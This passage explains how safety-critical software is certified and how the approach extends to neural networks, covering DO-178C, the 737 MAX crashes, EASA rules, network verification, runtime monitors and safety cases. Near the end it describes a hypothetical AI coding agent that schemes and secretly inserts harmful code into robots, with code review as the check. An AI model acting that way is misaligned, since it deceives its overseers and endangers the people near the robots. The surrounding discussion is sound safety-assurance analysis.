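Level D has 26 objectives, and level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none. The probabilities apply to the aircraft's functions. Meeting the objectives for level A does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178C does not claim that it does.

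Many of the objectives concern the link between what the aircraft needs and what the code does. For example, spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to push the aircraft's weight onto its wheels, and they must not all open in flight. In a simplified version of the rule on the Airbus A320, they open if the pilot has armed them and either both main landing gears carry weight or the wheels are spinning fast. Engineers break a rule like this into detailed requirements, and programmers write code for each one. Records link each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to its requirement. If a piece of code has no requirement, someone has to justify it or remove it.

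Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. For the spoiler rule, a single test in which the spoilers open can run every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which they stay shut. A tester could meet level B by making all three conditions true and then all three false, but a program with "and" in place of "or" would pass both tests. Level A requires tests in which each condition changes the result on its own:

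| Test | Pilot has armed spoilers | Weight on both landing gears | Wheels spinning | Spoilers should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. The program with the wrong "and" fails tests 1 and 4. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but this method can cover it with as few as 11 tests.

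When an objective needs an independent check, someone other than the author must do it. A programmer who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when he tests his own code.

None of this shows that the requirement is right. In September 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, leaning to one side. The second main landing gear touched down nine seconds after the first, and water kept the wheels from spinning fast enough. These were the conditions of test 3, so the spoilers stayed shut, as required. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

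Johnson and Butler criticised an earlier version of the standard, DO-178A, because approval depended more on how the maker had developed the software than on verifying the system. They quote the head of avionics at Britain's aviation authority, who admitted that the authority could not fully verify that the A320's software was free of errors. Much the same criticism applies to DO-178C. The best evidence for relying on the development process is the safety record. Airliners now make more than 30 million flights a year, and very few crash because their code failed to meet its requirements. That evidence was not available when the first of these aircraft entered service.

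### Spare computers and forced repairs

Computers also break down, so aircraft carry spares. Johnson and Butler consider five computers that vote on every output, each of which breaks down about once in 100,000 hours. The chance that three of the five break down during a ten-hour flight is about

$$10 \times (10^{-4})^3 = 10^{-11}$$

This is a hundred times better than one in a billion, but it assumes that one broken computer never disables the others. A computer breaks down on about one flight in 2,000. If even two in a million of these breakdowns disabled the whole system, the design would miss its target. Checking this by experiment would require deliberately causing more than a million faults, which would take almost two years at one a minute.

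Spare computers also make a design more complicated. Johnson and Butler describe an experimental F-16 with three computers that its designers deliberately left unsynchronised, so that lightning would be less likely to disable all three. Most problems in its test flights came from oversights in integrating separately developed systems. Voting among computers also doesn't protect against faults in a program that they all run.

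Accident investigators find some of the faults that testing misses. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched nose-down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control program was supposed to ignore such spikes but failed to when two came 1.2 seconds apart. The flaw had caused a dive only once in 28 million flight hours, so test flights would almost certainly have missed it. Investigators never established why the unit sent the spikes, but Airbus could still correct the program because the flight recorder showed what had happened and engineers could read the code.

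A regulator can make such a repair compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive, and an airline may not legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. A repair prompted by one airline's accident can therefore protect the passengers of every other airline that flies the same model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a certified model, crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. To compensate, it added MCAS, software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On both flights that sensor wrongly indicated a very high angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed again.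 The Lion Air crew, on the first flight, countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

MCAS did what its requirements specified. The mistake was in the safety assessment, where Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design.

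Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The original version could tilt the tail by 0.6 degrees and needed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force to activate. The final version could tilt it by 2.5 degrees, needed only a high angle of attack to activate, and also worked at low speeds. Some officials reviewing the aircraft at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know about the change. In a settlement with prosecutors, Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about it.

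More ordinary test flights would probably not have revealed the danger. The fleet had two crashes in roughly 500,000 flights before regulators grounded it. At that rate, 5,000 more test flights would have had only a 2 percent chance of including such a failure. A test designed around a failed sensor would have been far more likely to reveal the danger. Boeing had tried unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that it had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause them. A false reading also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots on both flights that crashed had to handle all of this at once. Even without these distractions, one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

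Boeing had insight into its own software. In 2015, one of its engineers asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But nobody properly traced the effects of one false reading through the whole aircraft, including the alerts and the pilots' response to them.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Most of the aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, because of an error in the display software that Boeing had known about since 2017. The Lion Air crew might have survived if a message had told them that the aircraft was lowering its nose because of the left sensor. This supports explaining each decision, although an explanation may come too late to help. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second crash had received information about MCAS after the first. They cut off the motor that moved the tail, but they were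 flying too fast to turn it back by hand.

Using a second, independent sensor and having a more independent review would both have helped. The repaired MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. Outside reviewers might have challenged Boeing's assumption about pilots, but the FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own employees. Independence alone would not have been enough, because a reviewer who knew only the early version of MCAS would have assessed the wrong design.

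Mandatory repair also failed at first. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash happened three months later.

### What a neural network changes

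Pilots and passengers do not get an explanation each time a computer moves a spoiler or the tail. But engineers can find the code responsible and the requirement behind it, which is how investigators learned so much about the A330 and the 737 MAX. Sifakis argues that people trust traditional systems because of evidence, including properties engineers can prove and limits they know. Aviation therefore shows that users can safely rely on a machine they do not understand when engineers understand it, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that nobody understands.

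A trained neural network breaks the link between requirement and code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing a standard for machine learning, contrasts software that people design for other people to read with a model whose detailed design comes from a machine. Suppose a network finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. Engineers can trace its code, which mostly multiplies and adds numbers, to a requirement to do those calculations. But what the network recognises depends on perhaps millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement. Testers also learn very little from structural coverage, because a single photograph can run every line of the code whether or not the network finds the runway.

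Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that certification requires developers to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test each requirement. Developers of the runway network would have to write down what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle, and if they could do that, they might not need a neural network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to the shift from requirements to data.

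### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill the gap with "learning assurance". The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must also perform well on new data and remain robust in all foreseeable conditions.

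For the runway network, developers would first state the conditions it will operate in, such as the kinds of airport, weather and light. They would then show that their pictures cover those conditions and are correctly labeled, train the network, and test it on pictures it has not seen. If no picture shows a runway under snow, a reviewer can spot the gap before anyone flies. This restores some traceability, because each operating condition can be traced to particular data and test results. But it does not show what the network learned from the pictures. Developers could include many pictures of snowy runways and still get a network that finds runways by the roads beside them, much as the COVID-19 models relied on lettering.

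EASA also describes explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. It says that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about the model's inner workings to find its errors and limits, while pilots and air traffic controllers need information that suits the task and the time available. But EASA accepts in the concept paper that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" and may then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. It therefore treats explanations as one part of the evidence.

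The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks there, even one that only warned pilots of something they had missed and had a better test record than any alternative. The association has a stronger case when it says that systems labelled "AI" should not be held to a lower standard of control than other aircraft systems.

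For now, EASA deals with the gap mainly by limiting what networks may do. Its concept paper says the agency will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes develop a component to a lower level if it has an independent backup, but EASA does not allow this reduction within machine-learning components. EASA told Halldale that it also forbids learning in flight, so developers must retrain a model on the ground and put each update through a controlled process.

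Testing can do much more at level C than at level A. If a function should fail less than once in 100,000 flight hours, about 300,000 hours without a failure would support that claim with 95 percent confidence. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year could collect those hours in a year, with the network running but not controlling anything.

### Where the rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they cover systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by 10 September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence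 consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it was due in 2026, but it had not appeared when Ryan's article was published.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the agency's guidance to systems that act with little or no human supervision, and also covers reinforcement learning. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems that act on their own under human oversight before 2035, or systems that people cannot override before 2050.

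The planned standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is also late. The two bodies set up their joint committee in 2019. A ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The 2025 draft covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C.

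The limit to level C is sensible, but it works only if makers classify the danger correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, the severity that corresponds to level C. A neural network doing the same job, if assessed with the same optimistic assumption about pilots, could therefore have come within the limit. The 2025 draft does not cover human factors, and EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on them. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A maker could test this by exposing ordinary airline crews in a simulator to the network's worst errors, along with all the alerts those errors would set off, and timing their recovery.

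## Combining tests with proofs, runtime monitors and safety cases

Engineers cannot practically run enough flight hours to show that a neural network fails less than once in a billion hours, and they cannot make up for this by reading the network as they read ordinary aircraft software. But they can prove some of its properties mathematically, and they can build a simpler device that takes over when it goes wrong. Neither method explains individual decisions, but combined with testing, each can support a stronger claim than the same amount of testing alone.

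### Proving something about every input

A test checks one input at a time, while a proof can cover every input in a region, even if there are infinitely many. If $f$ is the network, $R$ the region and $B$ the set of acceptable outputs, the property to prove is

$$f(x) \in B \quad \text{for every } x \in R$$

Verification software looks for a counterexample, an input in $R$ whose output lies outside $B$. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

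Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose a tiny network has one input, $x$, and two such units, and its output is $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. An engineer wants to prove that the output stays below 1.5 whenever $x$ is between −1 and 1. Each unit is at most 1, so a quick calculation that adds these limits shows only that the output is at most 2. The software therefore splits the problem into two cases. The second unit is zero if $x$ is positive or zero, and the first is zero if $x$ is negative. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds. A network with 300 units could have $2^{300}$ cases, far too many to check, so practical tools split only where the quick calculation is too loose.

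*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype's designers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks of 300 units each, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests don't cover all the cases between those simulated.

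The proofs closed some of those gaps. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They proved another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. They found that a third property was false for 35 networks, but later judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Another counterexample confirmed that one network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining.

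Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and acknowledge that this leaves a small doubt about the proofs.

The tools have improved greatly since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Some of those questions took days in 2017. The winning tool also proved all 18 properties set for the competition's largest network, a photograph classifier with 138 million weights. Large language models can have thousands of times as many weights.

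A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify, though. On a set of smaller image networks that the organisers had chosen to be hard, the winning tool settled only 38 of 60 questions. On networks that recognise road signs, it settled 36 of 45, all by finding counterexamples.

Eight of the 13 tools also made at least one mistake, either giving a wrong verdict or failing to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made only one while settling 3,164 questions. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

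A proof can reduce the amount of testing needed by ruling out a failure in some situations. Suppose engineers prove that a certain failure cannot happen in 90 percent of encounters. They then test 30,000 encounters drawn only from the other 10 percent and see no failures. By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate in that 10 percent is below 1 in 10,000, so the overall rate is below 1 in 100,000. Without the proof, they would have needed 300,000 encounters. To make this calculation, they must know how often real encounters fall outside the proof.

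### Why "never hit a pedestrian" is not a property of pixels

For ACAS Xu, engineers could define a dangerous situation by distances, angles and speeds. A car's camera instead produces millions of brightness values. To prove that the car always detects pedestrians, engineers would have to define the region $R$ that contains every image of a pedestrian and no other images. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and nobody can write one as a set of limits on pixel values. Images of a man in a dark coat at dusk and a child in yellow at noon may have almost no pixel values in common, and a life-size poster of the child could produce almost the same image as the child herself.

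Even a perfect detector would not guarantee that the car avoids hitting anyone, because that also depends on the car's speed, its brakes and what the pedestrian does next, none of which is a property of a single image.

For images, verification tools therefore usually prove something much weaker, called local robustness. Take one photograph $x$, and let $x'$ be any version of it in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The network is robust at $x$ if it gives the same answer for every such $x'$:

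$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{answer}(x') = \text{answer}(x)$$

The proof rules out a real danger, since tiny changes can fool many networks. But a pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more than $\epsilon$, so the proof no longer applies. And if the network's answer for the original photograph was wrong, the proof shows only that it will give the same wrong answer for slightly changed versions of that photograph.

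Training a network to be provably robust can also make it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, classified 84 percent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66 percent of the photographs, its answer was provably correct under all such changes. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified 57 percent correctly, and its answer was provably correct for only 35 percent. A developer who wants to avoid missing pedestrians might reasonably prefer a more accurate network without a proof of robustness.

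Researchers can get closer to proving a useful property by adding a network that generates images. In one of the competition's problems, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control its surroundings. A generator turns these into a camera image, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the true distance. Two tools each settled 20 of the 21 questions, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. Such a proof concerns distance, which matters for safety. However, it covers only images that the generator can produce, which might not include, for example, a lorry lying on its side.

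### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can avoid the problem of defining a pedestrian by giving the job to a device that doesn't need to recognise one. Suppose a driverless car has a second, much simpler computer with its own laser sensor, which measures the distance to solid objects. If the car travels at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to start braking and then slows at a rate $a$, it needs a distance of

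$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, $d$ is about 22 metres. If the sensor detects anything solid in the car's path within that distance, plus a margin, the second computer overrides the AI and brakes.

This second computer is a runtime monitor. Its program is short enough for engineers to read, trace to requirements and verify by conventional methods, as they would for aircraft software. The AI can remain opaque because the argument for safety no longer depends on the AI always being right. An eye-screening system could similarly use a program that checks each photograph's sharpness and camera model, and refers the patient to a specialist if either is unsuitable.

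A monitor needs a safe fallback for when it takes over. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a fast lane may cause another crash. An aircraft needs a different fallback because it cannot stop in mid-air. A monitor also cannot prevent every collision. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the car is too close to stop in time. A monitor that brakes too readily, perhaps for a cloud of steam, endangers the drivers behind.

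Despite these limits, the arithmetic is attractive. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the AI's mistakes, both fail together at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \text{ per hour}$$

or once in ten million hours. Showing that rate directly, with 95 percent confidence, would take 30 million hours without a failure. Showing the separate rates would take 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous mistake and 3,000 staged hazards without a miss. The confidence in the combined figure would be somewhat lower, at least 90 percent, because either result could be a lucky one. The combined rate is still ten times the one that Sifakis names for critical tasks, but far lower than anyone could show by driving the AI alone for 30,000 hours.

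### When the AI and its monitor fail together

The saving depends entirely on independence. The exact formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{AI fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses, given that the AI has failed})$$

Staged hazards don't measure the second probability, because they are not a sample of the AI's own mistakes. Imagine that the monitor misses 10 percent of hazards in fog and 0.05 percent elsewhere. If one staged hazard in 200 is in fog, the monitor misses about one in 1,000 overall, as the engineers hoped. But if fog also impairs the AI, half of the AI's mistakes may happen there. The monitor then misses about 5 percent of those mistakes, and the two fail together once in 200,000 hours, fifty times the rate given by the multiplication.

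Independence is often a fair assumption for hardware failures. Butler and Finelli note that engineers can give computers separate power supplies and housings and isolate them electrically, so that a fault in one is unlikely to damage another. Software can't be physically separated in this way. Khlaaf stresses that its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. If the designers of the AI and the designers of its monitor overlooked the same conditions, both systems will fail under those conditions.

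Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs much more often than they would if their failures were independent. In John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. On average, each version failed on about 0.07 percent of the million test inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

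A neural network and a laser sensor with a short braking program differ much more than two students' programs do, so their failures may well be closer to independent. Monitors may still be useful, but given the experiment, anyone who multiplies the AI's failure rate by the monitor's needs to justify treating the failures as independent. Without evidence of independence, the only safe upper limit on the combined failure rate is the AI's own rate of one mistake in 10,000 hours.

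Engineers can avoid the assumption by testing the monitor on the AI's actual mistakes. If they replay 60 recorded mistakes and the monitor catches them all, they can claim that it misses fewer than 5 percent. For an AI that makes one mistake per 10,000 hours, this supports a combined rate of one failure in 200,000 hours. To support a rate of one in ten million hours, they would need 3,000 mistakes. Collecting that many would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the combined system directly. Simulation can produce mistakes faster, but only of the kinds that the simulator includes.

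### People as monitors

Many developers rely on a person to catch the AI's errors. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the driver to intervene. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone.

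Her inattention was a serious failure, but the job also makes it hard to stay attentive. If a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 hours, a person who supervises it for 2,000 hours a year will see one about every five years. As the AI improves, the supervisor gets less practice, and it seems more reasonable to stop watching.

People's mistakes can also depend on the AI's. A doctor who reads an X-ray before seeing the software's answer may provide a nearly independent check. If she sees the answer first, it can influence her, as the biased predictions influenced the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Suppose doctors miss 10 percent of tumours when they read X-rays alone, but 40 percent of those the software has already wrongly cleared. A hospital that used the first figure to predict the combined miss rate would underestimate it by a factor of four.

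Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the picture of an ordinary bag, which helps keep screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A hospital could do the same with known errors made by its software. This doesn't help when there is no time to act, so a person is a poor monitor for a car that needs to brake within half a second.

### A safety case for an eye-screening clinic

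A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the evidence comes from trials, proofs, monitors and human checks, the argument has to explain how they jointly support that conclusion. British regulations have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

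*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layout for safety cases, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, the evidence is facts such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Many authors add defeaters, which are objections that would undermine the argument if they were correct.

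A clinic's main claim might be that screening with IDx-DR gets more patients with retinopathy to a specialist in time than its old system of referring everyone for an eye exam. A short case for this could look as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Objection that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds most disease in usable photographs | It flagged 173 of 198 people with disease in the trial | The trial recruited many people with high blood sugar, whose disease may be easier to see |
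| The clinic's photographs resemble those in the trial | Same camera and staff training; a monthly count of unreadable photographs | The clinic may replace the camera, or trained staff may leave |
| Patients with unreadable photographs see a specialist | A written procedure and a check of patient records | Staff may send patients home when the specialist has no appointments |
| Patients with a referral attend in time | Appointment records | Nine of the 25 young people flagged in Wolf and colleagues' trial did not attend within six months |
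| The clinic would notice if the software became less accurate | Experts regrade a random sample every month | The sample may be too small to reveal a moderate decline |

A patient with retinopathy gets care only if every step works. Suppose the software finds 87 percent of cases and 64 percent of patients with a referral attend in time, as in the two trials. Then about 56 of every 100 screened patients with retinopathy would reach a specialist. That is well above the 22 percent of young people who completed an eye exam after an ordinary referral in Wolf and colleagues' trial, so the main claim looks plausible, at least for patients like them.

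Laying out the safety case also helps the clinic decide where to spend its money. With perfect software and the current attendance rate, 64 of the 100 patients would reach a specialist. With the existing software and an attendance rate of 90 percent, 79 would. Reminders and evening appointments might therefore protect more patients than any improvement to the software or explanation of its referrals.

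If the clinic can't answer an objection well, it can look for more evidence or narrow the claim. For example, it could limit the case to one camera model and plan a new test before switching models. A case can also include per-decision explanations. Kapusta and colleagues treat explainability as one possible way to control some risks. A clinic that relied on heat maps for safety would need to add a claim such as "nurses who see the heat map catch at least half of the software's missed cases", and test it.

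### Safety cases for driverless cars

The main American standard for driverless cars, UL 4600, takes this approach. UL, a safety organisation, first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman helped to write it. The standard requires a company to write a safety case and lists many topics for it to cover, from unusual pedestrians to maintenance, but it does not require a set number of test miles. An independent assessor then checks the case. The company must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are on the road. For example, if the company claims that its car gives cyclists enough room, it could track how often the car passes within a metre of one. Following the standard is voluntary under American federal law.

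Waymo published a description of its approach to safety cases in 2023. Its main claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", and it groups hazards into three layers: the hardware and software, the car's driving behaviour, and the operation of the service. The August 2025 software release made cars pass stopped school buses, a fault that Waymo's process did not catch before deployment. Because Waymo has not published the complete case for each release, outsiders cannot tell whether the case left out school buses or included a claim about them based on weak evidence. They would need to know which to judge whether the company had corrected its process as well as its software.

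The United Nations has drafted a regulation on automated driving that would make safety cases a condition of approval in the countries that apply it. The draft also requires manufacturers to have a system for managing safety, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report on how their vehicles perform in use. An expert working party approved the text in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it that June. Requiring tests as well as a safety case is sensible because the tests give an authority some evidence that does not depend on the manufacturer's own argument.

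### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

A car has one main task and a definable place to do it, whereas a general-purpose AI model can do tasks as different as writing a poem and writing the control software for a robot. Lee, Zhu and colleagues give several reasons why a conventional safety case does not suit such a model. Developers discover many of its abilities only after training, so they cannot list every hazard in advance. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so a case may have to compare the AI with the people or software it would replace. The supplier may also change the model without the agreement of the business that uses it.

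Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose templates for these situations, including one for updates and one for comparisons where no right answer exists. Their example is a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. Templates save work and make it harder to forget a common hazard, but they can encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking about the particular system.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a harder example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. An imaginary company makes robots that work beside people, and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. One danger is that the agent schemes, secretly pursuing aims of its own, and puts harmful code into the robots. The company could build on a safety case from the AI's developer, but Barrett and colleagues note that developers do not currently supply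 such cases to customers. Without one, the company would have to argue mainly from its own safeguards, such as reviews of the code the agent writes, with little evidence about the agent itself.

### Confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and left many of the aircraft's hazards unresolved.

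Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear evidence favourably. She recommended instead asking engineers to find out how the system could be unsafe. The criticism is especially serious for opaque AI, because a long safety case full of good test results can look complete even if nobody thought of the conditions in which the network fails.

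Defenders of safety cases can accept much of this. Haddon-Cave himself recommended making the cases shorter and easier to understand, rather than abolishing them. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, which makes authors examine the arguments against their claim as well as those for it. For the eye-screening clinic, this means taking the table's last column as seriously as the one before it.

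This reply is only partly convincing, because a team can write down weak objections to its own argument and then answer them all. A better protection is to have the objections come from outsiders who have access to the system and gain nothing from its approval. A regulator could test these outsiders by planting a known flaw in a safety case and seeing whether they find it.

### What the people who approve a system need to understand

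Barrett and colleagues identify another weakness in safety cases, which has become more serious as AI has become better at writing. People used to have to understand a system to write a good safety case for it, so the document was also evidence that they did. A company under pressure to release a product can now have an AI draft a coherent case that none of its managers could defend. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that the person who approves a system should have to show separately that they understand it.

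Under their proposal, she would have to understand the decision she is making, how she has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. She should be able to explain each of these, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters.

The manager who approves the eye-screening system needs to know which claims would fail if the clinic bought another camera, and what would happen to patients if the specialist stopped taking appointments. She doesn't need to know why the system referred a particular patient. Some of the officials reviewing the 737 MAX did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, and a heat map for each of the software's decisions could not have made up for that gap in their understanding.

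There is still little evidence for the proposal. Barrett and colleagues applied it to two scenarios they chose themselves and found that it led them to improve the safety argument. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but have not yet tried these on anyone. A hospital could easily try something similar by asking the manager, before she signs, to predict the results of next month's checks. If her predictions are badly wrong, she has a good reason to delay approval or limit the software to fewer patients.
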